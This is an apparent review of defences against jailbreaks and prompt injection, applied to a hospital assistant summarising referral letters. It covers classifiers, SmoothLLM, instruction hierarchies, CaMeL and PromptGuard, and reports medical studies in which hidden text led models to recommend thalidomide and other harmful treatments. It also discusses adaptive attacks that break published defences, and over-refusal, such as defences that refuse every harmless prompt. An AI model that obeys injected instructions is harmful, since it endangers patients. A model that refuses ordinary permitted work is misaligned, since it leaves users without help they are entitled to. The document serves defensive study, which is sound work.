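2. They put a cheap classifier in front of the expensive one. The cheap classifier reads everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious. It can afford many false alarms, because an alarm leads to a second check and not to a refusal.
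3. They replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already calculated.

In slightly simplified form, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of the model's internal values at the current token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The team trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens so that one odd token would not stop a harmless answer. For one mid-sized open model, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When the probe flags an exchange, a full classifier checks it, and the final score combines the two results, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

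Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to try to make each system answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions, meaning answers that scored at least half as high as those of a model without safeguards.

| System | Classifier cost (first version = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
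|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. Anthropic puts its extra computing cost at roughly 1%.

The reduction in compute is the best-supported result. The evidence that the final version is also the most robust is weaker, because it rests on testers finding only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the first version's rate, they would have found about 3.7. If vulnerabilities turned up independently, testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time at that rate. The rewards and questions also changed between rounds. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in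 sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with much effort and automated tools.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% of requests to 0.05%, or about one in 2,000. In the team's own comparison of the four systems, the first version refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%. Both intermediate systems refused slightly less often than the final one.

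These classifiers would do little to protect the hospital's letters, because they are built to detect help with weapons, and an instruction to omit an allergy breaks no rule about weapons. Chen, Piet and colleagues point out more generally that safety filters cannot be relied on to catch injections, because the injected task may be harmless in itself. A hospital could write a constitution for its own assistant, but the probe also needs access to the model's internal values, which customers of a commercial model usually cannot see.

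### Randomised copies and the majority vote

SmoothLLM, which Templin and colleagues recommended to medical users, is a defence against jailbreaks. Robey and colleagues noticed that many automated attacks are fragile. These attacks add a string of characters to a harmful request, and the string often stops working if a few of its characters change. SmoothLLM uses this fragility in four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a percentage q of the characters in each.
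2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Check each answer with an automatic judge that decides whether it is a jailbreak.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, return one of those. Otherwise return one of the safe answers.

Let α be the probability that a single altered copy resists the attack. The probability that the vote resists is then

P = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, added up from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

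Here t is the number of copies that resist, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

Suppose the supplier uses five copies, so that at least three must resist. If α is 0.8, the probability of exactly three resisting is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205. For four it is 0.410, and for five it is 0.328. The total is about 0.94, so the vote is safer than a single copy. If α is 0.2, the same calculation gives 0.051 + 0.006 + 0.0003, or about 0.06, so the vote is worse than a single copy. With an odd number of copies, voting helps when each copy is more likely than not to resist, and hurts when it is less likely.

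The formula assumes that each copy succeeds or fails independently, with the same α. This is reasonable for a single prompt, because the software draws the random changes separately for each copy. The assumption fails if α is an average over different attacks. If half the attacks never survive the changes and the other half survive 40% of the time, the average α is still 0.8. But the vote always resists the first half and resists the second half only 68% of the time, so it resists 84% of attacks overall, not 94%. An attacker who can choose would use only the second kind, which would lower the rate to 68%.

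Robey and colleagues calculate α by assuming that an attack string fails exactly when at least k of its characters change. α is then the probability that at least k of the random changes fall inside the string. In their attacks on Llama2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of which fall in the string. If k is 5, nearly every copy would resist the attack. The calculation does not apply to an attack that keeps working after many characters change.

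In SmoothLLM's 2023 results, revised in June 2024, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna, an open model, and about half the time on Llama2 when neither was defended. With more than six copies of the prompt and one type of random change, its success fell below 1% on both. Even two copies reduced it a great deal, partly because a tied vote counts as safe. SmoothLLM only halved the success of PAIR's readable attacks on Vicuna and GPT-4. The team also adapted GCG to the defence and found the new version no stronger than the old one, but they were testing their own defence.

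SmoothLLM needs no retraining, but it runs the model on N altered copies of every request. It also makes ordinary answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed in each, Llama2's accuracy on a common-sense test fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%.

Random changes would be dangerous in the hospital's letters, where one altered digit can turn a 5 mg dose into an 8 mg dose. The method also needs a judge that can recognise a successful attack, but a summary that omits an allergy looks like any other summary. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces random typing errors with changes that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases. It reports the best balance of robustness and normal performance among the defences it compared, on three models and three attacks. Such changes would be safer for a prescription,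 but they may also preserve a plainly worded hostile instruction.

### Training the model to rank and ignore instructions

Developers can also change the model itself, for example through adversarial training on examples of attacks, as Goh and colleagues recommend. Mia and colleagues list methods that make a model forget harmful knowledge or that edit particular layers of it. Forgetting could stop a jailbroken assistant from explaining how to make a poison, but it could not stop an injection that misuses an ability the hospital needs, such as shortening a letter. Mia and colleagues warn that the protection training provides may weaken against new attacks and in other languages, and that training can make the model less useful. Training also requires access to the model, which the hospital's supplier may not have.

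*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposes training a model to rank instructions by their source. It compares language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, so a stranger's text has the same power as the owner's. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the 2024 version had three levels, and its developers trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of conflicting instructions. Chen, Piet and colleagues report that OpenAI then used the method in GPT-4o mini.

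The 2026 successor extends the ranking from three levels to five. This raises the number of pairs that can conflict from three to ten, so the training has to cover many more cases. The training also penalises the model more when a tool result overrides the trainer's safety rules than when the model confuses two neighbouring levels. This distinction makes sense for the hospital, because a letter that overrides a safety rule matters more than a user's message that changes the format of a summary.

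StruQ, short for structured queries, uses only two levels, the prompt and the data, but adds a barrier outside the model. Chen, Piet and colleagues built a program, called the front end, that receives the prompt and the data separately and joins them with reserved separator tokens. It also removes anything in the data that could imitate those tokens, so the data cannot contain a real separator. The team then trained the model on ordinary examples and on examples with an extra instruction in the data, where the correct answer ignores it. They believe ordinary instruction training is part of the problem because it teaches a model to act on instructions wherever they appear.

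In 2024 tests on Llama and Mistral models, StruQ cut the success rate of every hand-written attack to below 2%, with little or no loss of quality. Automated attacks were more successful. On Llama, the success rate of TAP, which uses another language model to write attacks, fell from 97% to 9%, but GCG's fell only from 97% to 58%. StruQ's training had included neither attack. The team concluded that StruQ was not yet fully secure. The front end can guarantee that untrusted text contains no real separator, but the model's handling of separators is learned in training and therefore not guaranteed.

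*SecAlign* (2024) uses similar separators but trains the model with preference optimisation. Each training example contains a task, some data with an injected instruction, and two answers, one that does the task and one that obeys the injection. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Developers can produce these examples automatically, without human labelling, by inserting an instruction from one example into the data of another. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), SecAlign reduced the success rate of both hand-written and automated attacks, including GCG, to nearly 0%. The same paper then presents attacks designed specifically against SecAlign and StruQ.

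A supplier with a single task could also use Jatmo, which Chen, Piet and colleagues describe as training a separate model for one task. It cut attack success to below 1%, but every new task needs a new model. That would be a serious drawback for a general assistant and a much smaller one for a hospital that only wants summaries of letters.

### Limiting what the software can do

The defences so far rely on the model or a filter to recognise an attack. System designers can instead assume that some attacks will succeed and build the system to limit the damage.

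Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. If the assistant only summarises, it does not need a tool for sending messages. Mia and colleagues describe Progent, which writes such permissions as exact rules about which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. Ordinary software checks every tool request against the rules, so no wording in a letter can override them. Progent can tighten the permissions during a task without approval, but needs approval to widen them. It cannot protect the text of a summary, and a wrongly approved permission weakens it.

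AttriGuard checks what caused a tool request by rerunning the decision with the outside text altered, to see whether the agent would still make the request. If the agent tries to send a record only when a certain letter is present, the letter is probably the cause. This catches attacks that fixed permissions would allow, but it requires extra runs and may raise false alarms in long tasks. It also works less well when the user has deliberately left the decision to the document.

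Human confirmation, such as the approval step that Goh and colleagues propose, depends on the person being able to see what is wrong and having time to look. A message to an unknown address is easy to question, but a missing item in a medication list is much harder to notice without rereading the letter, in which case the assistant has saved no time. A clinician who must approve hundreds of routine actions may also stop reading them closely.

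A stronger design, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) credits to Willison, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. A privileged model reads only trusted text, makes the plan and uses the tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted documents. Malicious instructions in a letter can therefore mislead only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything. However, an attacker can still corrupt the data used in a correct plan. If the plan is to send a summary to the address in the letter, the attacker can supply a false address, and the privileged model will send the summary there.

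### A referral letter in CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), proposed by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, closes much of this gap by recording where each piece of data came from and who may read it. The two models work as in Willison's pattern, but the plan is run by an interpreter, an ordinary program that sits between the models and the tools.

Suppose a clinician asks the hospital's assistant to summarise this morning's letter about a patient and send the summary to the patient's family doctor. Following the account in *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL would handle the request like this:

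1. The privileged model reads the clinician's request but not the letter. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of the Python language: fetch the letter, extract the diagnosis, medicines and allergies, look up the family doctor's address in the hospital directory, and send the summary there.
2. The interpreter starts the plan and fetches the letter. It tags the letter with its source, an outside sender, and its permitted readers, here the clinic's staff and the patient's own doctor.
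3. The quarantined model reads the letter and returns the requested facts. The interpreter stores them as tagged values. The privileged model never receives them as instructions.
4. The interpreter looks up the address and tags it as coming from the hospital directory.
5. Before the message goes out, a policy examines the tool, the summary, the address and all their tags. The address belongs to a permitted reader, so the policy allows the message.

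Suppose the letter contains a hostile instruction to send other patients' records to a stranger. The instruction never reaches the privileged model, and the plan contains no step for fetching other records, so the records are not sent. This protection works even if nobody recognises the instruction as an attack.

If the privileged model had written a careless plan that took the doctor's address from the letter, the attacker could have inserted a different address, and the quarantined model would have extracted it. But that address would be tagged as coming from an outside letter, and its owner would not be among the permitted readers, so a well-written policy would block the message.

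A third passage might cause the quarantined model to leave a penicillin allergy out of the summary. The plan would still be correct, the summary would still go to the right doctor, and the policy would allow it. CaMeL tracks where information came from and where it goes, but does not check whether it is true. For a hospital, this may be the most serious harm of the three, and only checking the summary against the letter would catch the omission.

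*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in the AgentDojo benchmark, while performance on ordinary tasks stayed comparable. These strong results depend on conditions that the hospital would have to meet. Mia and colleagues point out that CaMeL assumes the user's request is trustworthy and somebody has written the policies correctly. Information can also leak through a series of steps that the policies allow individually, or through side channels, such as when an outsider infers a secret from how the system behaves.

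CaMeL also requires the hospital to keep an up-to-date policy for every tool. It is poorly suited to requests such as "do whatever this letter asks", because the privileged model plans without reading the letter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the use of Python, whose flexible features make it hard to prove in advance how information will flow. The paper nevertheless considers CaMeL well suited to organisations that cannot retrain a model, because CaMeL works from outside the model. It also explains what CaMeL adds to a sandbox, a closed environment that limits a program's access to the system. A sandbox that permits email cannot distinguish a legitimate email from one that carries stolen data, whereas CaMeL can check where the contents came from.

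### PromptGuard: several defences in layers

Since every family misses something, developers often combine them. Alzahrani's PromptGuard has four layers and needs no retraining:

1. An input filter blocks a prompt if either a list of suspicious phrases or a small language classifier raises an alarm.
2. A structured format puts the system prompt and the user's message in separate, labelled fields.
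3. A second language model, called the critic, checks whether the answer still follows the system prompt.
4. A final step rewrites the answer to make it more cautious, for example by replacing direct medical advice with a suggestion to consult a professional.

The filter's two detectors work better together. On one set of injections, the phrase list found 70% of the attacks, the classifier 88%, and the combination 93%. But because the filter blocks a request whenever either detector raises an alarm, it produces the false alarms of both. Alzahrani reports that 4.2% of the errors or decisions were false alarms on average, often because a harmless request contained a word such as "override". The family doctor's letter correcting a dose could easily trigger the phrase list.

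In tests of the whole PromptGuard system on unseen attacks, the attack success rate fell from 28.1% to 4.5%, and response time rose by 7.2%. Attacks spread over several turns of a conversation succeeded more often, at 14.3%. Alzahrani calls these attacks adaptive but does not describe adjusting them to defeat PromptGuard, so they are not adaptive in the stricter sense of being tailored to the defence.

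There is reason to be cautious about Alzahrani's headline figures. The paper claims a reduction of up to 67% in successful injections, but the fall from 28.1% to 4.5% is a reduction of 84%. The small delay is surprising because a second language model, the critic, checks the answers, and Alzahrani lists the critic's delay as a limitation. The comparison with other defences is also unreliable because it describes StruQ as a set of hand-written templates for each task, when StruQ's main component is a specially trained model.

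PromptGuard also fits the hospital's problem poorly. Its format has fields for the system prompt and the user, but none for documents. A referral letter would presumably have to share the user's field with the clinician's request, which would give it the clinician's authority. The critic could detect if the assistant went off topic, but would have more trouble detecting that it had left out an allergy.

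Layers help most when they miss different attacks. If a filter misses 10% of attacks and a critic misses 15%, only 1.5% would get past both if their errors were independent. But an attack subtle enough to pass the filter is probably harder than average for the critic as well. Cunningham and colleagues found that, in their own system, the scores of a probe and a classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, and that the probe and classifier worked better together. Alzahrani's results show that the critic catches many indirect attacks that the filter misses, but not how often both miss the same attack.

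### What each family can and cannot stop

| Family | Can stop in principle | Cannot stop in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and marking | Instructions that the model ignores once it knows they are data | Any text that the model follows despite the warning or the marks |
| Input and output filters | Attacks that the filter recognises before harm occurs | Attacks that look harmless to the filter, and actions completed before an output check |
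| Randomised copies | Attacks that depend on exact characters or wording | Plain instructions that survive the changes |
| Training | Attacks similar enough to those in the training examples | Attacks to which the learned habit does not extend |
| Least privilege | Actions outside the assistant's permissions | Misuse of permitted actions, and false or incomplete text |
| Human confirmation | Actions that a careful person can see are wrong | Harm that looks normal, and anything that needs no approval |
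| Quarantined second model | Letters that try to add or change the steps of a plan | False data passed to a legitimate step |
| CaMeL | Changes to the plan, and movements of data that the policies forbid | False or missing facts in a permitted message, mistakes in the policies, and some side channels |

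## Controlled tests of models and defences

Only experiments can show whether a defence works in practice. The main medical experiments tested attacks on models with no added defence, and the main comparisons of defences did not include medical tasks. Neither covers a hostile referral letter sent to a defended medical assistant, so the hospital's supplier would have to combine the two kinds of result.

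### Hidden text in a patient's conversation

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in JAMA Network Open in December 2025, simulated conversations between patients and three inexpensive commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The team wrote 12 scenarios and chose an unsuitable treatment for each. These ranged from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy. Thalidomide can cause severe birth defects.

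Each conversation had six turns. In half of them, software added hidden text to the patient's message at the third turn, and the team checked whether the model recommended the treatment at the fourth. Some of the hidden text used the patient's circumstances to make the treatment sound reasonable, and some cited invented studies or guidelines.

Running each scenario three times on three models produced 108 conversations with an injection and 108 without. The models recommended the unsuitable treatment in 102 of the injected conversations (94.4%) and in four of the others (3.7%). The attacks always succeeded against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. All six failures were with Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide in all three runs and an opioid for a cough or flu-like illness in three of six.

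The bad advice was still present in 75 of the 108 conversations (69.4%) at the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety. The opioid scenarios are weaker evidence, because the models also repeated mildly inappropriate opioid advice in 10 of 36 conversations without an injection, compared with 18 of 36 with one.

The paper reports success in 33 of 36 conversations (91.7%) for extremely high-harm scenarios and 42 of 45 (93.3%) for high-harm ones, but the two counts seem to be swapped. It lists five extremely high-harm scenarios, which would make 45 conversations. The rates are so close that the conclusion is the same either way.

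In October 2025 the team tried the thalidomide scenario on three stronger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs with the injection, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None of the models recommended it without the injection. Five runs is a very small sample, because a model that recommends the drug 55% of the time would do so in all five runs about once in every 20 such tests. The team had also refined the attack, so it is unclear whether the newer Claude model was more vulnerable than Claude 3 Haiku or the attack was just better.

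The 108 injected conversations also provide less evidence than 108 independent ones would, because they are 36 combinations of model and scenario, each run three times. Even so, the difference between 94.4% and 3.7% is far too large to be due to chance.

The more important limit for the hospital is that the experiments simulated malicious code, for instance in a browser extension, that changes the patient's message before the model receives it. The hidden text therefore has the user's authority. A model trained to rank instructions by source might resist a hostile referral letter, which has no authority, better than these models resisted a hostile message. The team did not test this, or any separate defence.

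### Hidden instructions from the operator

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, published in Nature Communications in October 2025, considers a hypothetical attacker with even more authority, a third party that runs a chatbot on somebody else's model and adds hostile instructions to the hidden part of the prompt. The team tested this on about 200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymised intensive-care records. GPT-4 first shortened the notes from an average of 4,042 tokens to 696.

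The hostile instructions were meant to make the models discourage COVID-19 vaccination, recommend a dangerous drug combination, and add unnecessary scans. For four of the models, the table gives the share of notes that led to each recommendation before and after the attack.

| Model | Vaccine | Dangerous drug combination | MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% → 4.0% | 0.5% → 80.6% | 24.9% → 88.6% |
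| GPT-4o | 88.1% → 6.5% | 1.0% → 61.2% | 29.9% → 93.5% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.5% → 2.5% | 3.0% → 86.0% | 36.0% → 95.5% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 36.0% → 11.9% | 2.5% → 11.4% | 6.5% → 16.9% |

PMC-Llama, a model specialised in medicine, changed least under attack. The team found that it was poor at following any instructions, including hostile ones, so a hospital would not want this kind of resistance. Newer general models were no safer than older ones. Llama-3.3 was more susceptible than the Llama-2 models, and GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4.

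Developers train models to obey the system prompt, and these attacks exploited that obedience. Training a model to rank instructions by source would not help, because the hostile text already has a high rank. The experiment is therefore good evidence that safety training does not make a model refuse harmful medical instructions from its operator, but much weaker evidence about how a model treats instructions in a letter.

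The attack's success also depended on the kind of patient. The team had written the instructions with hospital patients in mind. On a second set of notes, which often described completed treatment, the instructions had limited success in changing GPT-4's vaccine advice, though a real attacker could have rewritten them to suit those notes.

The team tested two defences against the attack. First, they asked GPT-4 to tell normal answers from manipulated ones, and reported an accuracy below 1%. Guessing would be right about half the time if both kinds were equally common, so the figure probably refers to the share of manipulated answers that GPT-4 recognised. Second, they had GPT-4o paraphrase the prompt before the model answered, which lowered the attack success rate by an average of 33.4% on GPT-4o but only 5.7% on Llama-3.3. The team suggest that paraphrasing worked better on GPT-4o because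 the same model had written the paraphrases.

### Disguised requests and altered sick notes

The two studies above concern injections, while Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CARES*, tested jailbreaks of medical models. They had four language models write requests at four levels of harm, from harmless questions to plans for large-scale fraud, and then disguise each request in three ways: indirect wording, substituted words, or a role-play setting. More than 18,000 prompts remained after filtering, and the team tested 26 models on half of them.

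A second language model classified each answer as acceptance, caution or refusal. The team checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 196. Each answer then received a safety score from 0 to 1. Answering a harmless request or refusing a harmful one scored 1. Caution scored 1 on mildly harmful requests, 0.5 on moderately harmful ones and 0 on all others.

OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, at 0.71, and ClinicalCamel-70B and Mixtral-8x7B scored lowest, at 0.53. A program that refused every request would outscore them all, with (0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75, if the four levels were equally common, as they were when the team generated the requests. A high score may reflect frequent refusals rather than an ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

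The other reported measures do not settle the question. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a model flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. For all 26 models, the reported F1 equals 2A / (1 + A) within rounding, where A is the reported accuracy. This would happen if no model had answered any harmless prompt normally. That is hard to believe, so the team may have calculated the scores differently from how they describe.

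Comparisons between kinds of prompt are probably more reliable than the ranking of models. Safety scores fell markedly when the team disguised the requests, and indirect wording and role play lowered them more than substituted words did. Disguise also made harmless requests look suspicious, so models refused some that they should have answered. A strict model in a hospital could likewise refuse a family doctor's harmless letter because of its unusual phrasing.

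Chen, Li and colleagues also tried a defence in which they trained a classifier to recognise the kind of disguise and used its result to add a reminder to the prompt. Safety scores improved considerably for Claude 3.5 Haiku and two small Llama models, but only slightly for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The classifier correctly classified 97.7% of its validation prompts, but these used the same three disguises as its training data.

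Yadav and Yadav (2026), in *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails*, tested three commercial models with undisguised requests. They took ten public templates for doctors' sick notes and asked the models to change details such as the patient's name, the date or the diagnosis. Each model received 2,100 requests.

| Model | Images refused | PDFs refused | Plain text refused | All requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
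| GPT-image-1.5 | 0% | 6.7% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 91.1% | 7.0% | 66.0% |

Claude's refusal rate varied greatly with the file format, even though the requested change was the same, and much less with the wording of the request. If a safety rule caused these refusals, it did not carry over from images to text. But the count also includes replies in which a model declined to produce an altered document for another reason, such as being unable to edit images.

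It is also unclear how many of the requests a model should refuse. A receptionist filling in a template would make much the same request as a forger, and half the prompts did not mention that the document was a doctor's note. The study had no matching set of clearly legitimate requests, so its refusals could reflect either a good guardrail or over-refusal.

Yadav and Yadav measured how well people spot AI-altered notes, though they tested no defence. They showed 116 participants unaltered notes and the best AI-altered ones. The participants flagged 125 of 348 altered notes (36%) as suspicious. The reported precision of 45.1% implies that they also flagged about 152 of the 348 unaltered notes (44%), so they were more suspicious of the originals. The participants were not medical staff, and they saw only notes without visible editing errors. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a quick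 human check as the last line of defence.

### Sixteen defences on the same agent

Developers usually test their defences on different models and attacks, which makes the results hard to compare. Mia and colleagues ran 16 defences on one agent, which had tools, retrieval and memory. They used two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write the final answers. For each defence, they compared the agent's results with and without it.

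The models rarely gave harmful help in response to plainly worded harmful requests, even without a defence, which left little room for improvement. On XSTest, a set of 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, undefended Qwen gave harmful help in 3.67% of cases and Llama in 2.51%. Self-Reminder, which only adds a safety instruction to the prompt, lowered Qwen's rate to 1.01% without slowing the agent. SafeProbing, which looks for signs of danger inside the model while it writes, reached 1.00% but nearly doubled the response time, from 72 to 141 seconds.

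Differences this small are a poor basis for buying a defence. On Llama, the best-balanced defences lowered the success rate from 2.51% to about 2%, a reduction of about one prompt in 200. A language model judged the answers, and if it made mistakes as often as the judge in *CARES*, which disagreed with people in 2% of cases, its errors could be as large as the differences between the defences.

The team tested nine published jailbreaks on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. The jailbreaks succeeded 34% of the time on average against the undefended agent, roughly ten times the rate for plain requests, although the plain requests came from a different set. The next table shows the success rates with several defences and each defence's place in the team's overall ranking, which combines safety, usefulness and efficiency on XSTest with Qwen.

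| Defence | Average success of nine jailbreak attacks | Overall place among 17 set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.00% | 3 |
| SafeProbing | 5.11% | 2 |
| JBShield | 3.56% | 11 |
| Paraphrase | 0.67% | 13 |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 15 |

Prompt Guard stopped every attack because it refused every prompt, including all 250 harmless ones. Another defence, Robust Aligned, also refused all the harmless prompts. SmoothLLM took 825 seconds on Qwen, more than 11 times as long as the undefended agent. RPO was the slowest defence on Llama, at about 150 seconds.

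SafeProbing looks like the best compromise in the table, but the ranking makes its delay seem less important than it is, so a hospital should look at the delay in seconds instead. Mia and colleagues rescaled each measure so that the best set-up gets full marks and the worst gets none. Because SmoothLLM was so slow, an extra 68 seconds covers at most 9% of the scale for response time. Response time makes up 40% of the efficiency score, which is a third of the total, so nearly doubling the wait lowers SafeProbing's total by only about 1.2 points out of 100. Removing SmoothLLM from the comparison would raise that penalty without any change in SafeProbing itself.

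The best choice also depended on the model. Self-Reminder came first on Qwen, while Self-Eval, in which the model checks its own answer, came first on Llama. The undefended agent came third on Qwen and second on Llama. The ranking uses XSTest and gives no credit for stopping the nine jailbreaks, so these results do not show that defences are useless. An assistant that only trusted staff can use may need little more than the model's own safety training, but the same cannot be assumed of one that strangers can reach.

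A defence that works against one kind of attack may do little against another. Paraphrasing reduced the average success of the nine jailbreaks to 0.67%, but in the Nature Communications study it barely protected Llama-3.3 from hostile medical instructions. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and methods of paraphrasing differed. Paraphrasing probably did little in the medical study because the instructions were plainly worded and kept their meaning when reworded.

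Mia and colleagues also attacked the agent's planning, memory and tool use with AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents. They report that these intermediate steps can remain unsafe even when a defence blocks the final answer. If the hospital's assistant stored a hostile instruction in its memory but then produced a harmless summary, a test that checked only the summary would record the attack as failed, even though the instruction could still affect the next patient's letter.

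### What counts as a successful defence

The 2025 SoK *Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* also compares defences on security, efficiency and usefulness, which is still unusual. *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys. According to its table, 14 measured how well defences worked. Only five of these also measured whether the model stayed useful, and three measured the extra computation as well.

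Xu and colleagues propose a common set of measurements, which they call the Security Cube, and apply it to 13 attacks and five defences. For a defence, they record the reduction in successful attacks, the change in performance on ordinary tasks, and the extra tokens, time and memory. They define the defence success rate as

ν = (α − α_d) / α

where α is the attack success rate without the defence and α_d the rate with it. Mia and colleagues use the same name for something else, the share of harmful requests that the system handles safely, or 1 − α_d.

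The two definitions give very different results for the same experiment. Under the second definition, Self-Reminder on Qwen scores 99.0%, but the agent scores 96.3% with no defence. Under the Security Cube's definition, Self-Reminder scores (3.67 − 1.01) / 3.67, or 72%, and no defence scores 0%. A vendor's claim of "99% protection" may therefore include protection that comes from the model's own safety training.

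The Security Cube's formula can mislead when few attacks succeed without a defence. If five attacks succeed without the defence and four succeed with it, the defence scores 20% because of a single prompt. Readers need the success rates with and without the defence as well as the ratio.

The framework also measures whether an attack works on many models or only a few. If α₁ to α_N are its success rates on N models, the concentration index is

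CIPA = Σ (αᵢ / Σ αⱼ)²

For an attack that works equally well on ten models, the index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If the attack works on only one of them, the index is 1. Changing models may therefore help a supplier against an attack with an index near 1, but probably not against one with an index near 0.1.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A weak defence can look perfect when it is tested against a fixed list of attacks. Mia and colleagues tested 16 defences, including ICD, which shows the model examples of safe behaviour before it answers. ICD reduced the success rate of three attacks, GCG, Cipher and ICA, to 0%, so a developer who had tested only those three could have reported complete protection. But AutoDAN still succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 76% without a defence, and CodeChameleon succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 62%. An attacker who could choose among the nine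 attacks tested would choose AutoDAN, so its 66% success rate matters more than the average across all nine.

A developer can also unintentionally fit a defence to the list. The good result for the classifier in *CARES* holds only for the three disguises it was trained on. Attackers who knew about the classifier would look for a fourth, and the experiment does not show how well the classifier would handle it.

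The Nature Communications study includes a small adaptive test. Besides hostile prompts, the team studied attacks that tamper with a model's training and so do not work through prompts alone. Paraphrasing lowered the success of these attacks by 42.7% on GPT-4o and 16.9% on Llama-3.3. The team then added paraphrased prompts to the hostile training, as an attacker who knew about the defence could do. The benefit shrank to 10.5% on GPT-4o and disappeared on Llama-3.3, where attack success rose by 1.1%. The test shows that a defence can lose much of its value once attackers take it into account.

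*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did this on a much larger scale. The team adapted attacks to each of 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, which used a variety of methods, by combining automated searches with human effort. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although developers had originally reported rates near zero for the majority of them. The reported rates were low because the developers had tested against fixed lists of attacks, or against automated attacks too weak to find the gaps.

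This is the strongest experimental evidence that published results overstate protection. The team knew how each defence worked and spent considerable resources on attacking it, so nine out of ten ordinary attackers would not necessarily succeed. A hospital still benefits from a defence that stops careless attackers. But a supplier should not present a near-zero attack success rate from a fixed test as the risk from a determined attacker.

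Anthropic's latest classifiers did better against paid testers who could adapt their attacks, but Anthropic ran that test itself. CaMeL's good results come from a fixed benchmark.

An adaptive test that fails to break a defence proves only that the testers did not find a successful attack with the time and money they had. Reports of adaptive tests should therefore state how many attempts the testers made, what they knew about the defence and when they stopped.

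### Repeated attempts and false alarms

Even an accurate, low attack success rate can give a false impression of safety if an attacker can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 50% after 69 attempts and 63% after 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The paraphrase defence let through 0.67% of the jailbreaks in the comparison by Mia and colleagues. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 49% chance of at least one success. The real chance could be lower if a model that refuses one version of a request also refuses similar ones, or higher if the attacker learns from each refusal.

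To keep the chance of any success in 100 independent attempts below 1%, a defence would have to hold the success rate per attempt to about 0.01%. By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. Confirming a rate of 0.01% would therefore take about 30,000 attempts without a success. The nine attacks on 50 requests came to 450 attempts. Even if all of them had failed, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.67%.

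Limiting the number of attempts therefore helps, whatever other defence the hospital uses. The limit is easier to enforce for staff who log in than for outsiders who send letters, since an outsider can write under many names.

Filters have the opposite problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a filter catches 99% of hostile letters and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one letter in 10,000 is hostile. Out of a million letters:

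- 100 are hostile, and the filter catches 99 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the filter flags 9,999 of them.

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are correct. If the filter blocked every letter it flagged, the clinic would lose about 100 harmless letters for every hostile one it stopped. If staff checked the flagged letters instead, they would soon expect false alarms and might let a hostile letter through.

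The general formula for the share of correct alarms is

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

where s is the share of hostile letters that the filter catches, b the share of all letters that are hostile, and f the share of harmless letters that it flags. For half of the alarms to be correct in this example, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. XSTest, with 250 harmless prompts, cannot measure rates that low, because one wrong refusal is already 0.4%.

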